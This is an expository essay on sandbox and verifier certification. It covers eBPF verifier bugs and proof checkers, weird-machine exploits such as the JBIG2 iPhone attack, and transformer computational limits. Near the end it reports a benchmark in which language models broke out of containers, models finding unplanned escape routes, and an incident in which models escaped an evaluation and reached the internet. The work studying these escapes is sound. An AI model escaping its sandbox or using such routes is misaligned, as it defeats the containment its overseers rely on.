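One of the verifier's best-known bugs is listed as CVE-2023-2163 in the CVE catalogue, a public list of security flaws. The bug was in pruning, which skips paths by comparing states. The comparison works only if the verifier has recorded which registers affect the safety of later instructions. When a program added register r2 to a pointer in r1, the verifier could fail to record that the result depended on r2. It then left r2 out of the comparison and skipped paths on which r2 was large enough to move the pointer outside its permitted memory. An attacker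 could use this to read and write memory anywhere in the kernel.

Huang and colleagues count 325 memory errors in the eBPF subsystem that syzbot, Google's automated kernel tester, reported after January 2016. More than half date from 2023 or later. They treat these errors as verifier failures because the verifier had accepted the program that triggered each one. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) combines syzbot reports with kernel fixes and CVE records. It attributes the largest share of vulnerabilities to the runtime, meaning the helpers, maps and other kernel code that programs use, and a smaller share to the verifier.

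The disagreement is probably mostly about which component is at fault. If a helper crashes when a program calls it correctly, the mistake is in the helper, but the verifier still accepted a program that crashed the kernel. The distinction matters to anyone planning a proof, because even a perfect verifier would not fix the helper's mistake.

### Finding mistakes that cause no crash

Fuzzers generate large numbers of test inputs and are good at finding crashes. But when a verifier wrongly accepts a program, there is usually no crash, because the verifier finishes normally and the program may misbehave only on particular data. A fuzzer for a verifier therefore needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the verifier's answer was wrong.

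In *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, Sun and Su (2024) use the verifier's own decisions to find its bugs. Suppose register R3 holds 37 at some instruction when an accepted program runs. The tester inserts code there that reads forbidden memory if R3 is 37. The verifier should reject the new program, because the forbidden read can happen. But if it has wrongly calculated that R3 is between 10 and 30, it treats the new branch as impossible and accepts the program, which exposes the mistake. At least two of the bugs Sun and Su found would let a local user take over the machine.

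Another tool, BVF, adds checks to accepted programs so that the verifier's mistakes show up as errors when the programs run. According to *Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier with Structured and Sanitized Program* (2024), BVF found 11 vulnerabilities, six of them in the verifier.

Both methods need programs that run, so they can't detect safe programs that the verifier wrongly rejects. Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, wrote a separate definition of what each eBPF instruction does and when it is safe. Their tool, Veritas, generates a program, asks an automated solver whether any run of it could break the definition, and compares the solver's answer with the verifier's. It found 15 bugs:

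- Three made the verifier accept unsafe programs.
- Nine made it reject safe ones.
- One made it accept a pointless use of certain instructions on private memory.
- Two were ordinary memory and arithmetic errors in the verifier's own code.

One of the programs the verifier wrongly accepted undermined the argument that iterator loops always end. A numeric iterator stops because it keeps its position and end point in memory that the program can't freely change. The verifier did not check that it had been given a real iterator, so a program could pass a pointer into a map instead. A user could then keep the loop running forever by repeatedly changing the map from outside the program.

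The totals from these studies are hard to compare. Sun and Su claimed 15 bugs, but Lyu and colleagues could trace only 11 of them in the kernel's mailing lists. The studies also count different things, since some include misleading error messages or cases where the verifier rejects a safe program.

Each new oracle finds mistakes that the older ones miss. When Lyu and colleagues gave two earlier fuzzers, Buzzer and BRF, the exact programs that had exposed the new bugs, neither detected an error. Veritas also has gaps. It covers 50 of the kernel's 455 helper functions, and its tests reached 32% of the verifier's branches. It runs about 24 tests a second on 224 processor cores, compared with 700 for Buzzer. The verifier very likely accepts other programs that it should reject.

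Kernel developers have started to adopt the idea. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (2025), described building state embedding into the kernel. Fuzzers that now detect only crashes would then also detect when the verifier wrongly accepts a program.

### Proving the range arithmetic correct

For each arithmetic instruction, the verifier has a rule that calculates the range of the result from the ranges of the inputs. The rule is sound if the new range contains every result that the actual inputs could produce. The Agni project at Rutgers University checks these rules by proof instead of by testing.

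A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose registers hold numbers from 0 to 255, and larger results wrap round, so 256 becomes 0. A simple rule for addition adds the lower limits together and the upper limits together. If one register is between 10 and 20 and the other is between 5 and 7, the rule correctly gives 15 to 27.

Now suppose that one register is between 200 and 250 and the other between 10 and 20. The lower limits add up to 210 and the upper limits to 270, which wraps round to 14. The rule's answer is "from 210 to 14", a range that contains no numbers, so a verifier that used it might conclude that the program could never get this far. But the registers could hold 250 and 10, which add up to 260 and wrap round to 4. A sound rule has to notice that the upper limits overflow and answer that the result could be anything from 0 to 255. (Empty ranges are a live problem in the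 real verifier, and the subject of *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026).)

To prove a rule sound, Agni uses a solver to search for a counterexample. In the example, that would be a set of six numbers, made up of four limits and two values within them whose sum lies outside the calculated range. With 64-bit registers there are up to 2^384 combinations, too many to test one by one, so the solver has to analyze them all at once. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the rule is sound for every input.

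Agni generates its formulas automatically from the kernel's C code, which avoids the risk of a person copying a rule incorrectly. When it finds a counterexample, it also tries to write an eBPF program that demonstrates the mistake. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) reports that Agni checked 16 kernel versions, starting with 4.14, and found 27 previously unknown bugs. Six rules were still unsound in version 5.19. Their mistakes seem to have been latent, because the rest of the verifier didn't pass those rules the inputs that would expose them, but a later change elsewhere could have exposed them. Slides from the Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab (2024) show that Agni is now part of the kernel's automated testing, so it can check changes as developers make them.

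These proofs cover only the verifier's range arithmetic. Correct range arithmetic would not have prevented CVE-2023-2163, which was a mistake in pruning, or the iterator bug, which was a missing type check. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, found partial proofs like Agni's but no comprehensive formal study of the verifier. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this is because the verifier is large and changes rapidly.

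### Proof-carrying code

It may be easier to stop relying on a large checker than to prove it correct. George Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it is safe:

1. The host publishes its safety rules.
2. When a program arrives, the host goes through it mechanically and writes down a formula that is true only if the program obeys the rules.
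3. The supplier provides a proof of that formula and may use any method to find it.
4. The host checks the proof step by step and runs the program only if every step is valid.

Finding a proof can require a huge solver, but a much smaller program can check it, as with the closed sets in the busy beaver project. The host doesn't need to trust the supplier or the solver. If an attacker alters the supplied program, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer passes the check. If the proof still passes, the altered program is also safe.

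Necula and Peter Lee first tried the idea on packet filters, the job BPF was invented for. A 2021 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference proposed reviving it for Linux in a project called ExoBPF, which would freeze the kernel's part of the verifier and move most of the verifier's complexity into ordinary user programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that ExoBPF's proofs were very large and that the developers gave up.

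Hao Sun's eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) is less ambitious. It keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only when the verifier would otherwise reject the program. Cai and colleagues give an example in which a program writes two records, one after the other, into 800 bytes of space. The first record takes up n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800, and the second may use the remaining 800 − n bytes. The second record can never end beyond byte 800, because n + (800 − n) = 800. But the verifier tracks that record's start and length separately, each as a number between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

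With BCF, the kernel pauses and sends out a formula stating that n is in its range and that the write goes past byte 800. A solver outside the kernel proves that these two conditions can't both hold. The proof here has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. The kernel checks the proof and resumes verification.

In his letter to the kernel developers (November 2025), Sun reported that this got the verifier to accept 403 of 512 programs it had rejected, or 79%. Sun had drawn the 512 from a collection of 1,588 files by removing those that put the verifier through the same analysis as others. Cai and colleagues later tried all 1,588 files, and 1,226 of them (77%) loaded. The collection was built to study false rejections, so these figures don't show how often programmers run into them.

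BCF makes the verifier more complete but not more sound. The kernel still relies on the whole verifier, and now also on a proof checker of about 5,000 lines. Sun argued that this checker is much simpler than the verifier because it goes through a proof from start to finish and its 50 rules are independent, so developers can understand or add one without considering the rest.

### Mistakes in the proof checker

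Independent rules are easier to maintain, but a single false rule makes the whole checker unsound. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while writing a formal description of it. One was in a rule for comparing two products with a common factor, y × a and x × a. Under this rule, y × a is smaller than x × a exactly when three conditions hold: x and y differ, a is not zero, and y is less than x if and only if a is positive.

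BCF's checker relied on the rule that if y is greater than x and a is positive, then a × y is not smaller than a × x. This is true of ordinary whole numbers, but it can fail in an 8-bit register that holds numbers from −128 to 127. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, then a × y wraps round to −128 while a × x is 0, so a × y is smaller. The rule therefore contradicts the register's arithmetic, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Cai and colleagues used this to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as a proof of any safety condition. A kernel with this checker accepted their forged certificates.

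For some other steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the certificate gave. These made up 7.2% of the steps in the proofs for 361 of the test files. Cai and colleagues also found several memory errors in the checker, including a write past the end of an array, although Sun had reported that automatic tools found none during his tests.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with machine-checked proofs of three properties. It accepts a certificate only if the unsafe condition is impossible. Its C code has no memory errors, even when a request to the kernel for memory fails. Its time and memory use grow at most in proportion to input size.

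For the third property, Keel tracks its own work against a limit based on the size of its input and rejects any certificate that would exceed that limit. Cai and colleagues therefore only had to show that every loop counts its work against the limit, without predicting the worst-case behavior of Keel's data structures.

Keel loads the same 1,226 files as BCF's checker, rejects the forged certificates, and is about 1.3 times as fast in total inside the kernel. The two proofs that connect its 6,600 lines of C to its specification are about 65,000 lines long. AI tools (Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon) helped write the proofs and the short program that prints Keel as C code. Their use matters little for the proofs, because the proof assistant Lean checks every step, but the printing program is part of the trusted base.

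Keel replaces only the proof checker, so the kernel still relies on the verifier to request a proof of the right formula. Other projects would replace more of the verifier. VEP, by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025), requires programmers to annotate their C code, verifies the code outside the kernel, and leaves a small checker for the compiled program. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) describes a tool that generates certificates automatically. A proposal at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) would limit certificates to a small language designed for eBPF, which should make them easier to check than general mathematical proofs.

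None of these designs ensures that the helper functions are correct. *BeePL* (2025), which builds safety into the programming language and its compiler, assumes that the helpers work properly and leaves proofs about them to future work.

### Verified checkers for native code and WebAssembly

Sandboxes for ordinary machine code have simpler rules than eBPF, so proofs can cover more of the checker. Google's Native Client let web pages run x86 machine code in the browser. Its checker had to handle x86 instructions of varying length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, possibly a forbidden one that the checker never saw.

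Native Client prevented programs from jumping into the middle of an instruction by dividing code into 32-byte blocks. No instruction could cross from one block into the next, and a program had to round any calculated jump address down to a multiple of 32, so 1,003 became 992. Every such jump therefore landed at the start of a block, where the checker had also started reading an instruction.

In *RockSalt*, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012) built a new checker for these rules and proved in Coq that any program it accepts stays inside the sandbox. They described the allowed instruction patterns formally and generated most of the checker from that description as tables. The rest is less than 100 lines of C, and the checker was smaller and faster than Google's. The proof depends on a formal model of the x86 processor, which they tested by comparing its results with those of real processors.

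WebAssembly hosts usually rely on a compiler to keep programs in their sandbox. A program's memory can be up to 4 GB, and the program refers to each location by a 32-bit number, which the compiled code adds to the memory's starting address. This is safe without a bounds check only if the host reserves enough address space after the memory and the upper half of the 64-bit register holding the number is zero. A compiler bug that leaves nonzero bits there could let the program access the host's data.

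Johnson, Thien and colleagues (2021) developed VeriWasm, which checks compiled machine code so that the host no longer has to trust the compiler for memory isolation. They proved the method sound, found no false rejections in their tests, and described its use at Fastly, which runs customers' WebAssembly programs on its servers.

*Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing Using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays in the sandbox. WaVe (Johnson et al., 2023) deals with the functions through which WebAssembly programs reach files and the network. These functions correspond to eBPF's helpers, and a program could misuse them even if its memory were perfectly sandboxed.

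Each proof still depends on things that it doesn't establish:

| System | Specification | Software outside the proof | Machine model | Proof tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agni | What counts as a sound range | The translation from C to formulas, the C compiler, the rest of the verifier | What each eBPF instruction does | The solver |
| Keel | The meaning of formulas, the behaviour of kernel functions | The verifier, the program that prints the C code, the C compiler | The definition of C, the processor | Lean |
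| RockSalt | The sandbox rules | The C version of the checker, its compiler, the browser's part of Native Client | A subset of x86 | Coq |
| VeriWasm | The list of isolation properties | The tool's own Rust code and compiler, the host's functions | The effects of x86-64 instructions | The soundness proof of the method |
| vWasm | What staying in the sandbox means | The software that builds and runs the compiler, the host's functions | A subset of x86-64 | F*, a proof-oriented language |

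### Proofs about an incomplete machine

Errors in the machine model are the hardest to notice, because the proof remains valid. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Julien Vanegue, 2014) examines how an attacker could get round a proof through the safety rules, the memory model, the machine description or the logic itself. A proof covers only the behaviour in the model. If the real machine can do more, an attacker may be able to build a computer out of the extra behaviour while the official program follows every rule. Vanegue calls this shadow execution.

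The page-fault machine shows how far this can go. A model that describes only what instructions do would leave out its computation entirely, because it executes none. A proof in that model could truthfully state that no forbidden instruction ever runs. (A sandboxed program couldn't set up that machine, so the danger lies in effects that ordinary programs can trigger.)

The usual reply is that a proof is still worth having because it leaves fewer places for mistakes. The best evidence comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and a range of other compilers with randomly generated programs. All the other compilers sometimes produced wrong code, but after about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no such errors in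 the parts of CompCert that the proof covered.

The same tests also support Vanegue. CompCert sometimes produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for the 16-bit field, because CompCert's model of the processor omitted the field's size limit. The assembler, a separate program, happened to reject these instructions, so the error did no harm. The proof was valid, but it was about a processor whose instructions could hold larger numbers than the real one's.

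Vanegue's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the word "proved" on its own, but it gives little reason to prefer a checker without a proof. All 13 bugs in BCF's checker were ordinary mistakes in rules and code, and Keel's proofs rule out such mistakes without any model of caches or memory chips. Once somebody notices that a model omits something, its developers can add it, and some recent processor models include page-table lookups. Until then, a smaller checker doesn't protect against the omission, because a checker of 100 lines would accept a program that exploits a hardware effect missing from its rules, just as one of 22,000 lines would.

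## What attacks on deployed sandboxes show

An attacker who can't get a forbidden program past a checker can look for an input that causes an error in approved software. If the software keeps running after the error, further inputs may push it through states its designers didn't plan for, allowing the attacker to program it as an unintended computer. Security researchers call such a computer a weird machine, a term that Dartmouth College traces to a 2009 talk. Vanegue warned that such an attack can succeed without contradicting a proof about the sandbox.

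### The intended machine and the real one

Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, defines the idea exactly. He starts with the machine the programmer intends, which has a finite set of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. A user sends a pair, and the server stores it. When anyone sends the same password again, the server prints the secret and deletes the pair.

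The intention includes a security property. Someone who sends the server n messages should have at most an n in 2^32 chance of obtaining another user's secret, which is no better than guessing passwords. With a million messages, they would succeed at most about 0.02% of the time.

To run the server, the programmer has to write a program that imitates the intended machine on an ordinary computer. The computer has many more states than the intended machine, and Dullien divides them into three groups:

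- Sane states represent a state of the intended machine, such as "the server holds these three pairs".
- Transitory states occur on the way from one sane state to the next, for example when the program has stored a password but not yet the secret.
- Weird states are all the others, and they correspond to nothing the programmer intended.

A programming mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program can put the computer into a weird state. The program keeps applying instructions written for sane states. Each new input then changes memory in an unplanned way, so it works like an instruction for the weird machine. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that violates one of the intended machine's security properties. He prefers this to the common practice of showing that an attacker has achieved Turing-completeness.

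### One flipped bit in two versions of the server

Dullien wrote two versions of the server. The first stores its pairs in a fixed, flat array of 5,000 slots, which it searches from the beginning each time. The second is more efficient and uses linked lists. Each record has three cells, for a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The two versions do the same job when no errors occur.

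He then gives the attacker unrealistic power. Besides sending messages, the attacker can stop the program once, at any moment, and flip any one bit in memory, but not in the processor's registers.

That is enough to defeat the linked-list version. In Dullien's example, the attacker first arranges for one of their own records to sit just before the victim's. They then flip a bit in an address so that it points one cell too far, and the program reads the record out of position:

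| What the cell holds | What the program takes it for |
|---|---|
| The attacker's secret | A password |
| The address in the attacker's record | A secret |
| The victim's password | The address of the next record |

After the flip, the exploit takes two messages. The attacker first sends their own secret as if it were a password. The program finds a match and deletes the supposed record. As part of the deletion, it writes the address of a free record into the third cell, overwriting the victim's password. In the example this address is 12, so the attacker then sends 12 as the password and receives the victim's secret.

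Rules about where a program may jump, like Native Client's, would not have stopped this attack, because the server executed only its own instructions, in an order its programmer allowed.

The flat array contains no addresses, so a bit flip can only change a password or a secret. Dullien lists five possible effects and argues that an attacker could have achieved almost the same without one. An attacker who knows the original password could have retrieved the pair and stored it again under the altered password. An attacker who doesn't know the original doesn't know the altered password either. A flip can also produce a weird state in which two pairs have the same password. The attacker can then retrieve one secret after the other, but Dullien shows that they could get the same outputs without the flip.

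Imitating a flip may take up to 10,000 extra messages, because the attacker has to fill the slots before the right one and empty them again. The flip is therefore worth at most 10,000 additional guesses out of 4.3 billion, or about 0.0002%. (Dullien concludes that the attacker does not gain even one bit of advantage, meaning a doubling of their chances. His argument supports this only for attacks of at least 10,000 messages.)

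Dullien shows that the flat-array server has weird states, and therefore a weird machine, but one that is of no use to the attacker. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) reports his result slightly differently, as an argument that some classes of weird machine can be shown not to exist.

### What the proof assumes

The proof covers only a single bit flip. It assumes that the registers are protected and that the program's instructions are kept apart from its data, so the attacker can't alter the code. It also assumes that the attacker sees only the numbers the server prints and can't measure how long it takes to answer, and that the flat-array version is secure without a bit flip. The proof relies on two lemmas that Dullien states without proof, on the grounds that a reader can easily check them against the code.

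Dullien's program listing shows an effect missing from his list of five. When the server deletes a pair, it sets the password to zero but leaves the old secret in the next cell. An attacker can flip one bit of that zero to give the old secret a password they know. This gains them nothing in Dullien's security game, because the victim stores a secret but never collects it. On a real server, the victim might collect the secret privately, and the attacker could then read it too. Adding an instruction to erase the secret would fix the problem. The proof would also need a game in which victims collect their secrets.

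Even so, the comparison matters for certifying a restricted environment. Both versions implement the same intended machine but differ in how the programmer laid out the data, so an analysis of what the server is supposed to compute could not tell them apart.

Dullien expects programs like the flat-array server to be rare, since attackers with enough time to prepare can usually find a way in. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary on later work, calls an exploit a constructive proof of vulnerability. It also argues that fixing the original mistake does little good, because other mistakes will lead to the same weird machine. An exploit does prove vulnerability, but failing to find one does not prove that a program is secure, just as failing to construct a universal machine in a system does not prove that none exists. The claim about fixing mistakes is too strong for Dullien's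 example, in which a different data structure left the attacker with a weird machine of little use.

### An image decoder that did arithmetic

In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, captured an iPhone exploit that the spyware company NSO Group had supplied and that had been used against a Saudi activist. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, analysed it. The exploit arrived as an iMessage attachment and took effect without the victim clicking on anything. The attachment's name ended in .gif, but the phone identified image formats by their contents, so the attackers could use that name to reach more than 20 decoders. They chose the decoder for JBIG2, a 1990s format for scanned black-and-white pages, and put the image inside a PDF.

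JBIG2 has no scripting language. A file is a series of drawing commands, which the decoder carries out once, in order. To save space, the file can store one copy of a letter, which the decoder draws wherever that letter appears. Further commands then correct the pixels by combining two images with a logical operation, such as AND or XOR.

Because of a programming mistake, a 32-bit total in the decoder could wrap around to a small number, which made the decoder reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. The attackers used this to corrupt the decoder's record of the page's size. Drawing commands could then reach memory far outside the page, and operations meant for pixels worked on any bits the attackers chose.

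The attackers used more than 70,000 of these commands to build a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a circuit for comparing numbers. It searched the phone's memory and calculated the addresses they needed for the next stage. They couldn't do this in advance because the addresses vary from one run to the next.

In the machine Beer and Groß describe, the decoder goes through the file once, so each gate operates only once and the computation always ends. They therefore claim too much when they argue that the commands can compute any computable function because they can form NAND gates, and that the result is equivalent to JavaScript. The computation was also small, since a textbook 64-bit adder has about 320 gates. If each command implemented one gate, 70,000 commands would be enough for about 200 additions.

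Certificates that JBIG2 files can't perform arbitrary computation and that decoding always stops could therefore both have been correct, even while the weird machine was running. The decoder broke a different guarantee, that it would touch only its own memory.

### How the attackers left the decoder's sandbox

The process that decoded the image ran in a sandbox, so the attackers still had to get out. Beer and Groß (2022) found that the computer made of drawing commands served only to make the phone evaluate an expression hidden in the file. The expression was written in a small language that Apple's software uses to filter lists, for example to pick out names that begin with "t". Before 2007, function expressions in this language could use only five built-in functions: sum, count, minimum, maximum and average. Apple then let them call methods from the system's libraries, which turned the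 language into something close to a general scripting language.

An expression had only the permissions of the process that evaluated it. But the sandbox allowed this process to send data to a telephone service outside the sandbox. The service unpacked almost any kind of object, and the attackers found a combination of objects that made it evaluate a second expression. This expression downloaded the next stage of the attack from the internet and ran it.

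The escape involved no memory corruption, so defences against memory errors had no effect on it. Beer and Groß could not clearly say where the features ended and the vulnerabilities began. A proof that every process stayed within its own memory would have remained valid throughout the escape.

Apple fixed the decoder's mistake and reduced the number of image formats that an attacker could reach in this way. It also moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor, a sandbox for incoming messages that the attackers had bypassed. iOS 15.1 then restricted the expression language. Beer and Groß say this reduced the language's computational power, but most of the changes they list limit its authority. Expressions could no longer perform certain operations with major side effects, such as creating and destroying objects. A language with that restriction might still perform any calculation.

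### Computation that leaves no trace in the instruction set

The JBIG2 attack needed a programming mistake, but microarchitectural weird machines can run on a processor that works exactly as designed. A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. The microarchitecture is the hardware that carries out the instructions, including the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Caches affect how long a program takes, but the instruction set defines the program's results without reference to them.

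*Computing with Time*, by Evtyushkin, Benjamin and colleagues (2021), shows how a program can use these differences in timing to compute. The program can store a 1 by loading a chosen piece of data into the cache, or a 0 by removing that data from the cache. To read the bit, it times an access to the data. A fast access means 1, and a slow one means 0. Reading a 0 destroys it, because the access loads the data into the cache.

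The machine's logic gates depend on speculative execution. When a processor reaches a branch before the branch's direction has been determined, it predicts the direction and starts executing instructions on the predicted path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards their results, but any data they loaded stays in the cache. For an AND gate, the program triggers a wrong prediction, and the instructions on the predicted path load the output's data only after loading both inputs. The processor has time to begin loading the output before it detects the error only if both inputs are already in the cache, so the output ends up in the cache exactly when both inputs were there.

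Under the instruction set's rules, the discarded instructions never ran, so someone who can inspect every register and memory cell will find no sign of the gate's work. Stepping through the program with a debugger destroys the computation. Evtyushkin and colleagues used such gates to compute SHA-1, a widely used hash function, and to hide malware until it received a trigger.

Microarchitectural weird machines are becoming more practical. *Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first one took 26.5 minutes to compute SHA-1 on two blocks of data and leaked about 40% of its intermediate values into ordinary registers or memory. A later design took 923 milliseconds and leaked about 1%. The paper's own design, Flexo, is about 25 times faster than that one and comes with a compiler, so users can write programs in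 C or C++. Flexo stores each bit as a pair of opposite values, so a pair of equal values indicates an error.

According to *Computing with Time*, these machines can violate formal proofs and sandboxes. This is a serious problem for proofs about what a program computes. A checker might prove from the instruction set that no accepted program can calculate a hash, and an accepted program could still calculate one.

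Proofs about authority are less exposed to this technique. To act on a hidden result, a program has to copy it into an ordinary register and then use an ordinary instruction. If the sandbox has no instruction for opening files, hidden gates don't add one. Wang and colleagues contrast these machines with Spectre, an attack that uses speculative execution to read data across a protection boundary. Spectre does break a guarantee of limited authority, and can do so with very little computation.

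### Escapes from containers

Containers usually don't restrict what a program can compute, so attacks on them test only the limits on its authority, meaning what it can access or change. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files and network, but it shares the host computer's kernel. Developers often run AI agents in containers and let the agents execute any code they write.

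*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well language models can break out of containers. It has 18 scenarios: four in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software that runs individual ones, and six in the kernel. In each scenario, the researchers introduced a known weakness and told the model to read a file on the host. The host was a virtual machine, so a model that escaped its container was still confined.

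Eight of the scenarios involve no software flaw at all. The container simply has a permission that it shouldn't have, such as write access to the host's configuration files or control of the program that starts containers. The other ten depend on published flaws. The researchers graded all 18 for difficulty from 1 to 5:

| Difficulty | Scenarios with an excessive permission | Scenarios with a software flaw | First results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
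|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | 0 | High success rates |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 40% of attempts succeeded |
| 4–5 | 0 | 5 | No successes |

Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts, including those at levels 4 and 5, where earlier models had failed. One of the hardest scenarios required it to exploit an old mistake in the eBPF verifier. In each of its 14 failed attempts, the sandbox had crashed. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the first tests, so longer runs may account for some of the improvement.

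These results show that a capable model can find and use an unnecessary permission, which its developer may have granted for convenience. They don't show how likely a model is to escape from a well-maintained container, because the models had instructions to escape and nobody was monitoring them for suspicious behaviour. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* also notes that the first results revealed no new flaws.

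During development, models also found four routes out that Marchand and colleagues had not planned. In two of them, the model used a network connection that the container allowed to log in to the host with publicly known default credentials, without attacking the container. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a real evaluation by exploiting vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure that they could reach, and gained access to the internet.

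### Computation and authority

Some of these attacks needed very little computation. Dullien's attacker sent two messages after flipping the bit, and the JBIG2 computer only had to find some addresses and start an expression. In the container scenarios, models could compute without restriction from the start, and whether they got out depended on the container's permissions and on flaws in the software enforcing them.

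Restricting computation can still make an attack harder. The developers of the JBIG2 exploit had to build an adder from drawing commands because the phone's PDF software did not appear to run JavaScript. Less skilled attackers might have given up. A simple language also needs less code to implement, and Dullien argues that complexity in the attacked program helps the attacker. These are reasons to prefer a weak language, but neither is a guarantee.

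Certifying a sandboxed program's authority requires examining everything the program can reach. Beer and Groß recommend that this set be as small as possible, that developers be able to list it, and that it be short enough for a person to review. Apple's system for sending objects between processes met the second condition, because developers had to declare every method that another process could call, but it failed the third. A method that accepted a general type of object also accepted every type derived from it, and for the most general type that included the vast majority of classes in the system. The telephone service had declared such a method, so a reviewer who saw the service on a list of permitted services would learn almost nothing about what an attacker could make it do.

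## Whether a language model is a bounded computer

A language model is a restricted environment even without a sandbox. Most language models use the transformer design, which carries out a fixed series of simple operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Researchers have proved limits on what those operations can compute, whatever the values of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A certificate based on these limits would therefore not require anyone to understand what a model has learned. But the limits get weaker as the model generates more text, and they can disappear when other software stores that text and feeds it back.

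### What a transformer can compute before it writes anything

To choose the next token, a transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares each token's list with the others and takes an average of them, weighted by the comparison. A small network then combines this average with the token's own list. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the input.

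Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. This class is defined using circuits of threshold gates, each of which takes any number of bits and outputs whether at least k of them, or at most k, are 1. A problem is in TC0 if such a circuit solves it for every input length n, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and the depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output) is the same for every n.

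For example, a TC0 circuit can compute whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For each odd k, one gate checks whether there are at least k 1s, another checks whether there are at most k, and a third checks whether both conditions hold. A final gate checks whether both hold for any k. The circuit has a depth of three regardless of the number of bits.

An algorithm must also be able to build the circuits. Otherwise the circuit for inputs of length n could contain the answer to whether the nth Turing machine halts, and the family would solve the halting problem although nobody could construct it. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore require that a Turing machine with memory proportional to log n can print the circuit for length n.

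Their proof assumes that the transformer holds at most c log n bits at each position, for some constant c. With n = 1,000 and c = 2, that is about 20 bits. The transformer then becomes a circuit as follows:

1. Any function of 20 bits can be written as a table with 2^20 rows, or about a million. A circuit of depth three can look up the answer. In general the table has n^c rows, and this is a fixed power of n.
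2. Comparing two positions is a function of their bits, so a larger table of the same depth can do it. The circuit makes all the comparisons side by side.
3. Attention has to add up n numbers twice, once for the total weight and once for the average. Threshold circuits can add n numbers of this size at a fixed depth, a, however large n is.
4. Multiplying each position's numbers by its weight is another table lookup, and so is the small network at the end of the layer.

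Each layer therefore has depth 9 + 2a. Turning the tokens into numbers adds 3 at the start, so a transformer with 100 layers becomes a circuit of depth 903 + 200a. This formula does not include the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to transformers processing all positions at once, a design choice that makes training very large models fast enough to be practical. They suspect that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. A later design that gave up some parallelism might not.

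Log precision is a generous assumption because real models use a fixed number of bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers without intermediate text place them inside TC0.

### A task that seems to need more than one pass

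Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a list of n swaps, such as "2 and 5". Finding the ball's final position means following a finite automaton with five states. Problems of this kind are complete for a class called NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve them all, TC0 and NC1 would be the same. Most researchers believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. If they differ, no transformer can find the ball for every list of swaps without generating any text before its answer.

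(Merrill and Sabharwal's own list of tasks that are too hard includes solving a system of linear equations. The hardness result they rely on applies to the version in which the unknowns can't be negative. Without that condition, the problem is probably easier, though still thought to be outside TC0.)

The bound has two weaknesses as a certificate. First, it describes what happens as inputs get longer, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may solve hard problems easily when inputs are short. Second, TC0 includes substantial computations, such as multiplication, division and sorting. Merrill and Sabharwal also describe a transformer that can evaluate any TC0 circuit written out in its input, so a user could choose which of these computations it performed.

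### What intermediate text adds

The 2022 proof does not cover a model that reads its own output, but language models normally do this. They generate one token, add it to the input, and run again. A model that works through a problem in text before answering is using a chain of thought.

A model can easily follow the ball with a chain of thought by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the latest swap, so a small table is enough to determine it. Each token passes through all the layers again, so n tokens give the computation n times the depth.

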